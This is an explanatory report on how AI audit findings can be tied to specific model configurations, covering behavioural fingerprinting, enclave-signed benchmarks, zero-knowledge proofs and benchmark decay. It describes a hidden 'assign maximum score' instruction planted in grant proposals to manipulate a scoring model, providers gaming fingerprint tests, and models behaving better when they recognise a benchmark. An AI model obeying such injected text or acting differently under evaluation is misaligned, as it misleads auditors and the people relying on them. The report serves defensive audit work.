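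The codes contain some information about the model. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the undated name pointed to that snapshot. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no codes with any other name.

### What the codes do not show

The study counted codes but did not test whether the model's behaviour changed when the code did. A new code might mean new weights or only a different group of servers. The totals also don't show how many codes were in use at the same time. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer API omits it.

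Some APIs report how likely the model considered each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which programs reach a model, and watched for lasting shifts in those probabilities. Over more than four months they flagged 37 suspected changes. None was at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included gpt-4o-2024-08-06, but one was in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service.

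The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different months and the 2025 study ignored small shifts, counting a change only when a reading was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. Together, the studies suggest that most of the codes marked different servers running much the same model. Ristea and Mavroudis are right that an auditor can't tell from the field whether a finding still applies, but their data don't show that the snapshots became more or less safe.

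Server faults can also make a finding inaccurate, even if the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how infrastructure bugs alone made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, and a hash of the weights would still have matched while some customers received worse answers than an auditor had seen.

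### Recognising a model by its answers

Ristea and Mavroudis propose two ways to tie a finding to a configuration: hardware attestation and behavioural fingerprinting. Hardware attestation uses secure chips to provide evidence of what ran, but it needs the provider's cooperation. Outsiders can do behavioural fingerprinting by sending the model test prompts and comparing its answers over time. Ristea and Mavroudis don't build such a system, but other researchers have.

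Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use the following procedure:

1. Send a fixed set of prompts several times each, 800 short requests in all, and convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents it.
2. Repeat this every few hours.
3. Measure the distance between the new answers and the first set for each prompt, and add up the distances.
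4. Mix the old and new answers, split them at random into two groups, and measure the distance again. Do this many times. If very few random splits give a distance as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation.
5. Combine the evidence from successive rounds, and declare a change when it passes a set threshold.

In trials with hourly fingerprints, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and less precise weights at the first fingerprint after each change. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

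Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes with fewer tokens by finding prompts where two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, which they call border inputs. At temperature 0 a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, and then only one token appears.

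Suppose the two tokens are equally likely. If nothing has changed, the chance that n requests all return the same token is 2 × (1/2)^n. That is 25% for three requests but only 0.2% for ten, so three identical answers are weak evidence of a change. The researchers combined up to five such prompts per endpoint and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days detected lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, showing that the hosting company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year on the cheap endpoints monitored.

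### Weaknesses of behavioural fingerprints

Coverage is a bigger obstacle than cost, since the researchers could find border inputs on at most 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method failed on two others because the API hid the reasoning, which contains the first tokens the model produces. *AgentProv* (2026) points out a similar difficulty with AI agents, whose APIs may return only an action and no ordinary text to compare.

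A fingerprint also doesn't show what changed. When Leshin and colleagues' system reported a change at the hosting company Parasail, the cause was a move to another hardware provider after a machine failed. An auditor who reopened a safety finding after every such alarm would do a lot of unnecessary work.

The opposite error is more dangerous. A filter that blocks only requests about weapons would probably not react to the letter "x", so a fingerprint made from harmless prompts could stay the same after someone removed the filter. This worry is realistic, since *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) found an intermediary program that switched off the safety filters of Google's Gemini without logging the change. To detect this, an auditor would have to include some of the dangerous requests in the fingerprint.

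A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and keep its answers to them the same. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest disguising the tests as ordinary traffic and using two sets of prompts, one public and the other secret and regularly replaced. If the answers change only on the secret set, the provider may have adapted to the public one. They accept that fingerprinting cannot prove a model's identity against a provider determined to cheat.

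Contracts may also be an obstacle. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI developers and found that six restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either explicitly or through clauses on competing products that could extend to it.

Finally, the auditor has to take the first fingerprint during the audit. A hospital that starts monitoring in June can detect changes after June, but it can't tell whether the model had already changed since an audit in March.

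### What a request hash leaves open

A request about Ben's certificate includes the certificate or its hash, so a hash of that request also fixes which certificate the answer is about.

An AI auditor's written scope usually identifies the model only by name. If the auditor signs a report that includes a hash of the scope, a reader can later confirm that the auditor agreed to the client's request to test "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" for a particular risk. The reader can't tell from the hash which weights, instructions and filters the auditor tested, or which ones customers now get under that name.

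Abraham and Bucknall examined documents from nine developers. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, and seven published safety figures, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them was the one in the published evaluation. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't state which dated version OpenAI tested.

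Anthropic came closest, because it stated that it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Using the highest score is a cautious way to estimate danger, but that score doesn't describe the product a customer buys.

Abraham and Bucknall scored only what outsiders can see, so the companies may keep better records internally. They also found evidence that more precise identification is practical. The hosting company Replicate identifies each model version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

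### Which changes should end a verdict

Trivial changes could cancel a verdict that depends on a single hash of the whole configuration. For example, if the hidden instructions include today's date, the hash would change at midnight and the verdict would expire.

OpenAI's codes give a rough idea of how little such a verdict would cover. A finding on gpt-4o-2024-08-06 tied to the model's most common code would have applied to about one request in ten. The auditor's tests would also have been spread over so many codes that no single code had enough tests to support a conclusion.

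A rule for reassessment can also be too loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that reassesses later versions of a model only if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Removing a safety filter adds no capability, so it would not trigger a reassessment on that ground. The GPT-4o update might not have triggered one either, since the problem was the model's manner.

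Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the kind of change. A large shift in abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. Measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. If a component such as the hidden instructions, a filter or a tool changed, the provider would have to log and disclose the change within a fixed time. Their thresholds are only illustrative, and they warn that providers might keep scores steady on the chosen tests while the model drifts elsewhere.

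An auditor also needs to know which findings a change affects. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update should reopen only the parts of an evaluation whose subject, conditions or assumptions it alters. The table applies that idea to two invented findings, the first from testing the model without filters and the second from testing the complete service.

| Change | "The model can't write working attack code" | "The service refuses requests for attack code" |
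|---|---|---|
| New weights | Reopen | Reopen |
| Filter removed | Keep | Reopen |
| Hidden instructions rewritten | Probably keep | Reopen |
| New tool for running and correcting code | Reopen | Run a short check |
| Move to different chips | Run a short check | Run a short check |

To use such a table, the auditor has to record which components each finding depends on, and the provider has to disclose when those components change. Live certification would need the same information. Providers may not want to publish their filters, since attackers could study them, but they could publish a hash and a date for each component. If a filter's hash changed, the auditor could ask to see the new filter in confidence.

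Some findings go out of date even though the system stays the same. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, including the emergence of attack methods that weren't known at the earlier assessment. Similarly, when an authority revokes Ben's certificate, the file and its hash stay the same, but Maria should no longer rely on it.

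## Benchmark results signed by secure hardware

A provider can give stronger evidence of what it ran if the hardware signs a record of the software and data. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method. This design is the closest existing counterpart to a signed validation response because the signed record identifies both the model and the test by hash.

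### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a protected area within an ordinary computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the machine's owner can run a program there but cannot read its data or interfere with it.

Outsiders also need evidence that the enclave is running the right program. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how attestation provides it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it. The chip signs these hashes, called measurements, with its private key.

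To check the result, an outsider follows the certificates to the manufacturer and compares the measurements with the expected ones. This is much like how Maria's program checks Ben's key, except that the trust anchor is a chip maker.

The outsider must also know which software the expected measurements stand for. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can rebuild it and calculate the hash. Otherwise the measurements show only that the software hasn't changed since the last check.

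### What the developer and the auditor load

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model to a hospital, and an auditor has a secret set of test questions. The developer won't hand over the weights, and the auditor won't hand over the questions. The design has three steps, the first of them optional:

1. If the model is too big for the audit enclave, the developer sends it in encrypted form to another enclave, which compresses it by storing the weights less precisely. That enclave signs the hashes of the full and compressed versions and publishes them in a transparency log, a public record that anyone can consult.
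2. A new enclave starts and creates an encryption key, and its attestation shows that the key really came from inside it. The developer uses the key to send in the model, and the auditor uses it to send in the test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can tamper with the signing. It then publishes one overall result, with a signed record that contains the hashes of the model and the test.
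3. A third enclave serves the hospital. It downloads the audit record, receives the model from the developer, and shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. The hospital sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer, with a signed statement that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The hospital can then verify that the model answering its queries is the one in the log, which it can't do with an ordinary hosted model. If an answer is harmful, the hospital can show a regulator the signed statement as evidence that the audit missed something.

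Schnabl and colleagues say the audit record ties the result to the two hashes, but in their protocol's pseudocode the enclave signs only the hashes and publishes the result separately. A system built exactly from the pseudocode would leave the result unsigned.

The protocol also omits replay prevention, though the researchers acknowledge that a real system would need it. Replay probably does less harm here than with certificates, since an old record remains true of the model and test it names. But an old record could mislead a hospital if someone has since found a security flaw in the enclave.

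The first step lets a developer have the compressed model audited and then give customers the full one. The signed hashes prove that the compressed model was derived from the full one, but they don't prove that the two behave alike.

### Six goals and two kinds of attacker

Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals:

| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The signed record includes hashes of the model's weights and code. |
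| Audit verifiability | Each result belongs to an approved version of the test. |
| Confidentiality | The weights and the test questions stay secret. |
| Transparency | The public can see the enclave's software, the steps for building it, and the hashes of the model and test. |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one user's session remains for the next. |
| Output verifiability | A user can confirm which model produced an answer. |

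The design has to withstand two kinds of attacker. A network attacker can intercept, alter or fake messages between the parties. A privileged or physical attacker, such as a dishonest data centre employee, can copy the machine's memory, restore it to an earlier state, or try to infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

The researchers exclude attacks that only stop the system from working. This is a serious omission for an audit, because a company that controls the machine could cut the enclave off before a bad score reached the log, or repeat the test and let only the best score through. The public would see a genuine signature and no sign of the missing runs. The enclave could log the hashes of the model and test before the test begins, so that a missing result would be visible.

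### The prototype

The researchers built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where the model had to run on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip (GPU). They used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran it on 500 prompts from each of the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (prompts that may provoke toxic replies).

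The enclave was compared with three other set-ups. Two ran the same compressed model without an enclave, one on the same number of processor cores and the other on a machine of the same price. The third ran the model at higher precision on a GPU.

| | Enclave | Same number of cores | Same price | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
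| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of XSum summaries to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference came from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

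The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the GPU. A typical summary was 38 tokens long, so at these speeds 500 summaries would take nearly three hours in the enclave and about a minute and a half on the GPU.

The enclave had no clear effect on the scores. With only 500 questions, chance could easily explain the differences among the three set-ups that used the compressed model. Compression probably lowered the scores, because the full model on the GPU scored 7.5 percentage points higher on MMLU than the compressed model in the enclave. A hospital that used the full model based on the compressed model's audit would therefore be relying on a score for a noticeably different system.

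The MMLU result also shows that a single signed score can leave out how many answers were undetermined. The model's accuracy was 51.4% if the software counted unreadable answers as wrong and 57.4% if it excluded them, so about one answer in ten was unreadable. The software also skipped any prompt that was too long for the model. With almost no extra work, an auditor could have the enclave sign separate counts of right, wrong, unreadable and skipped items.

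### Faster chips and a test of a Google model

Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with built-in enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found much lower overhead on newer hardware by running models on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection reduced the number of tokens processed per second by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but the loss could reach 30% to 40% with standard software.

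One of the models that Asad and Grunseid tested had 229 billion parameters and ran on up to eight GPUs, so auditors can now use enclaves for more than very small models. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and measured speed but did not test whether the protection resists attack.

In August 2026 Google extended the idea from research models to a commercial one, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google was not supposed to see the questions. AVERI used prompts from the industry group MLCommons that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had protected nothing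 secret, because it used the old public model GPT-2 and part of a public dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Trask and colleagues describe a procedure for such tests in which each party supplies a nonce to guard against replay, a protection missing from the 2025 protocol. Both parties must also approve all the code before it runs. If one party wants to hide part of its code, software checks that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

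The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Gemini's software contained proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or check it against the list. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get identical files, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

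The announcement's claim that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore too strong. An enclave protects its users if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against them. Here the cloud provider also owned the model, and the evaluators had to trust it on the points they could not check. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement.

The technical report gives no scores and does not describe a signed result that outsiders could verify. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can run a confidential test together, but it did not produce a public verdict like the one Schnabl and colleagues designed.

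### Publishing the hash of a rubric

In both of these systems, the test includes its own scoring rules. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) covers a case where the rules need separate protection. A public agency uses an AI model to help score research proposals, and a human panel makes the final decision. Applicants who could read the scoring rubric might write their proposals to score well with the model, but if nobody outside the agency could check the rubric, the agency might quietly change it after seeing who had applied.

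The proposed solution is to publish hashes of the criteria before using them. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of hashes for the approved model, the rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs the model, then puts the list in a public log that records when the entry was made. Pinkas's drafts identified a validation policy by its hash in much the same way.

An enclave then scores each proposal and signs a record of the inputs, the software and the output. Someone with that record, the agency's list and the chip maker's certificates can check that:

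- the signature came from a genuine chip;
- the model, rubric and prompts match the published hashes;
- nobody has changed the scores or comments since;
- the evaluated file is the one the applicant submitted, which requires the original for comparison;
- a trusted authority supplied the time stamp, and it predates any dispute.

The agency's software removes hidden content from the proposal outside the enclave, before the model reads it, because an applicant might hide an instruction such as "assign maximum score" in white text. The software records hashes of the file before and after this cleaning and reports anything suspicious. But the enclave's signature can't show that the cleaning left the applicant's real arguments intact. An auditor would have to repeat the cleaning to check that.

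AI auditors could use the same method, because many benchmarks have a second model grade the answers. An auditor who logged the hash of the grading instructions before the test could not relax them afterwards without leaving a trace.

However, readers can't tell from a hash whether the instructions are good, and a hash would not satisfy ISAE 3000's rule on access to the criteria. An appeal board or regulator would have to read the rubric in confidence.

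Bicakci also warns of a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own list of approved hashes, and would prefer an independent body to keep it. The paper describes a design and reports no working prototype.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Zero-knowledge proofs are a way to avoid trusting a chip maker. They let one party prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs.

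*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the developer first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test text, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The developer runs the model on that text and proves that the committed weights produce the claimed score. Enclave audits could adopt the same order by logging the model's hash before the auditor picks a test.

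For 512 tokens of text, producing the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can verify it in under half a second. These times are sums of measurements and estimates for separate operations on artificial data, so a complete run might take longer. If each of 500 test items needed its own proof, producing them all for the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 hours.

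Unlike an enclave, this method reveals the test text to the developer, so the auditor needs new questions for every audit. It also scores how the model processes a given text, and a test in which an AI agent works for hours would require far more computation.

Enclaves are a more realistic choice for frontier models today than systems that prove individual answers. *NanoZK* (2026) measured proofs for small components and only projected its performance for GPT-2, a model from 2019.

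### What companies offer

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the products of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in September 2026. Amazon, Google and OpenAI offered tools for evaluating models, but none of the three cryptographically signed the results, so a customer who forwards a score from such a tool can't prove that the score is unaltered. OpenAI's tool was due to close on 30 November.

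Anthropic and Google do sign parts of their models' reasoning, so that their systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back. Google and Amazon also rent out enclaves, though neither offers them through its main service for using AI models. Microsoft, which the survey did not cover, has a service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model and its hidden instructions it has approved, according to Bicakci.

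Ansari rates signed evaluation results as needing more research, meaning they are roughly five to ten years away. That seems too pessimistic for simple benchmarks, given the 2025 prototype and the Google pilot. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle had shifted from computing power to the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

### What can go wrong behind a valid signature

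Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip maker. If a chip's secret leaked, an attacker could sign false results that would pass every check. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. But each extra enclave holds a copy of the weights and questions, and a flaw in any enclave could expose both.

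The signed measurement covers only what the enclave hashed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in a system built on enclaves, eight of them severe. In one case, the system loaded settings after taking the measurement, so an insider could have changed its behavior without changing the signed hash.

How much this matters depends on who might cheat. A hospital mainly worries about a careless or mildly dishonest supplier, and attestation would make cheating much harder for that supplier. Two governments checking each other's AI systems under a treaty each face a more capable opponent. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

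Much of an AI audit can't run inside an enclave. Software can ask 500 questions and count the answers, but it can't interview employees about whether managers ignored a warning. In METR's October review, experts judged a written argument, and a signature from a chip would have added little. Even in technical testing, a skilled tester often invents the next prompt after reading the last answer. An enclave could record such a session, but nobody could approve the whole test in advance.

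Finally, a valid signature shows that a test ran as described, but the test may still be a poor one. Liang and colleagues caution that their certificate "should not be read as a broader guarantee about a model's safety". The ToxicChat figure of 2.4%, for example, depends on a small classifier that decided which replies were toxic. The enclave would still sign a wrong figure if the classifier missed a certain kind of abuse, or if the model recognised the benchmark and behaved better than usual.

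## Evaluation criteria that change, and certificate rules that do not

An auditor can log a hash of the audit criteria before a test, but this helps a relying party only to the extent that the criteria determine the verdict. In certificate validation, naming the policy is useful because the policy, the certificate and the date together determine whether the certificate is valid. If two competent auditors can apply the same audit criteria to the same model and reach different verdicts, a hospital relying on the audit learns much less from knowing which criteria were used. Anyone who wants to borrow rules from certificate validation has to answer this objection.

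### Why two servers should agree

Suppose two companies run validation servers from different makers, and each server receives the same chain for Ben's certificate. Freeman and colleagues describe a basic check that takes the certificate, the time to check for, the trust anchors and a few settings, such as which issuing practices to accept. The client and server have agreed on the algorithm beforehand and refer to it by a registered number. The server checks each signature, date and constraint, and each check has a definite answer.

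If both servers also hold the same revocation data, they should agree on whether the chain is valid. In practice, they may disagree because one finds a chain that the other misses, reads only full revocation lists while the other also accepts online answers, or has a bug. But an engineer can trace such a disagreement to a difference in the inputs or a mistake in the software, so resolving it isn't a matter of judgement.

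### Choices in a certificate policy

Certificate policies do change, and writing them takes judgement. An administrator must decide which authorities are careful enough to trust and whether fresher revocation data is worth a slower check. She may have to drop a signature scheme after mathematicians find a weakness in it. Two companies can reasonably make different choices, and either may revise its own later.

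However, the administrator makes these choices before Maria's program asks about Ben, so no choices remain when the request reaches the server. A policy that also required a judgment about whether Ben was creditworthy would lose this advantage, unless it specified a formula for making that judgment.

AI auditors also make many choices in advance, such as which risks to examine and which tests to run, but they continue to use judgement during the audit. They may have to decide whether an odd answer was a refusal or a failure, whether a safeguard is "adequate", or whether an unexpected finding deserves a closer look. The main difference from certificate validation is when the judgement happens, and some parts of an AI audit are much closer to certificate validation than others.

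### One test name and two scores

Some apparent disagreements disappear once the tester states the full criteria. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzle games whose rules and goals an AI agent must work out by playing. ARC Prize's *Results* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 a score of 100.00%, dated 17 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, 100% and 70.3%.

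Both scores are genuine, but they come from different harnesses, ARC Prize's word for the scaffold around a model. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

The table shows how much the harness matters. The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results table, which doesn't list the harness, so its place in that column is an inference.

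| Model | Provider adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first with the adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with the standard harness. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the older GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

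OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about the right set-up in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could retain its reasoning and condense old context. Its official score was only 7.8%, because the standard harness discarded the reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

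Both positions are reasonable because the harnesses measure different things. A researcher comparing models on equal terms needs the standard score. A hospital that will use OpenAI's model with those two features switched on should care more about the adapter score.

ARC Prize decided in September to report both scores and label them clearly, but its results table doesn't name the harness used for the 100.00% score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage mixed the two, comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% from the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. The fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

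RFC 3379's rule on naming the policy works well here, as long as the name covers the harness, the set of questions and the reasoning setting. The same condition applies to SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research group runs only 484 of them and significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Its scores from January and March 2026 are therefore based on different criteria, though the test has the same name.

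### A test that stayed the same and wore out

SWE-bench Verified also shows the limits of naming the criteria. Each problem is a real bug in an open-source program that a programmer has since fixed. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. Software then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. The scoring is almost as mechanical as certificate validation, so two testers who checked the same fix would normally get the same result.

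OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Three engineers had separately reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the test and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

One reason is faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. In one case the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a model that fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail.

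OpenAI picked problems that its own model found hard, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the other 362. But if no model could honestly pass those 82 problems, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

The other reason is that models had evidently seen the answers in training, since the programs and their repairs are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns, while a judge model rated how much they revealed. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description for some problems.

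Exposure in training can also hide a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned of the parameter from the program's release notes. An equally good programmer who had never seen those notes would probably have failed.

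The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified did not change between August 2024 and February 2026, so their hash would have been the same, but a score of 80% no longer meant the same thing. A certificate policy can similarly become unsafe without being edited if someone breaks a signature scheme it accepts. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", which works a little like revocation because it warns people who look up the test before relying on an old score.

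Replacing a worn-out test may not help for long. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation.

### Version numbers for tests

METR has replaced its own tasks in a more orderly way. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to a February progress report (METR, 2026), the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones to measure better models.

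When a test is nearly exhausted, the result also depends more on how the tester analyses it. After METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, its time-horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less.

In January 2026, METR introduced version 1.1 of its measure, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In November it added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' skills relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

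METR still offers the version 1.0 results, with their data and code, on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a reader who finds an old figure can check how it was produced. The best remedy for criteria that become less useful over time is to give every version a number and never reuse it, as SCVP does with server configurations.

A version number doesn't make two versions comparable, though. When METR moved to version 1.1, its estimates changed mainly because of the new tasks and random variation. If one audit used version 1.0 and the next used 1.1, a model could appear to improve when only the test had changed. An auditor can check for this by running the old model on the new tasks, unless the developer has retired that model.

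A version number would not have exposed the problem with SWE-bench Verified either, because the benchmark's tasks hadn't changed. Somebody has to notice that a version is no longer useful and withdraw it, and a developer whose models score well on it has little reason to do so.

### How far evaluators agree

METR's newer tasks also depend more on opinion. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Researchers at another organisation might have found a few useful.

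The best evidence on agreement between auditors would come from two who separately examined the same AI company against the same criteria. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, but narrower tasks provide indirect evidence.

OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro by using an automatic filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks and then reviewing them in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 of them broken. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken.

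The reviewers also disagreed about what was wrong. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the whole benchmark was tests that let incomplete repairs pass, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. When the agents had identified a type of fault, the engineers' judgement overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The engineers could read the automatic analysis after forming their own opinion, so fully independent reviewers might agree less often.

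These reviewers had a shared list of faults and a narrow question about a piece of code. Auditors deciding whether a company's safety culture is adequate would probably disagree more.

Analysts can disagree even when they accept the same data. METR calculates each task's difficulty from the average time of the people who completed it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also accounted for failed human attempts, which raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate is safer to rely on than any one model's horizon.

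*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. On the same 228 tasks, going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A customer who read that one model's horizon was ten times another's would also need to know how long each horizon was.

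### Thresholds that leave room for judgement

A number in the criteria doesn't always settle whether they have been met. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". A company reaches it when AI capabilities are progressing, or are expected to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

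In an autumn 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's published assessment, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. "Twice" is precise, but people can disagree about which measure of progress to use, how long a rate must last to count as sustained, and when AI began to contribute much.

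This is an imperfect test of agreement, because Anthropic has an interest in the answer and Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted assessment. But METR had extensive access and still found that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about how to combine that evidence.

Auditors can reduce such disputes by registering a detailed definition before they look at the evidence. For example, they might count monitoring as adequate if it flags at least 95 of 100 staged attempts at sabotage and a person responds to each alarm within an hour. Two auditors who used the same 100 attempts would then mostly agree.

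Someone still has to judge whether the staged attempts resemble what a capable model would try. A company that knew the definition could tune its monitoring to those attempts and neglect others. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the company's, and to protect the criteria against gaming.

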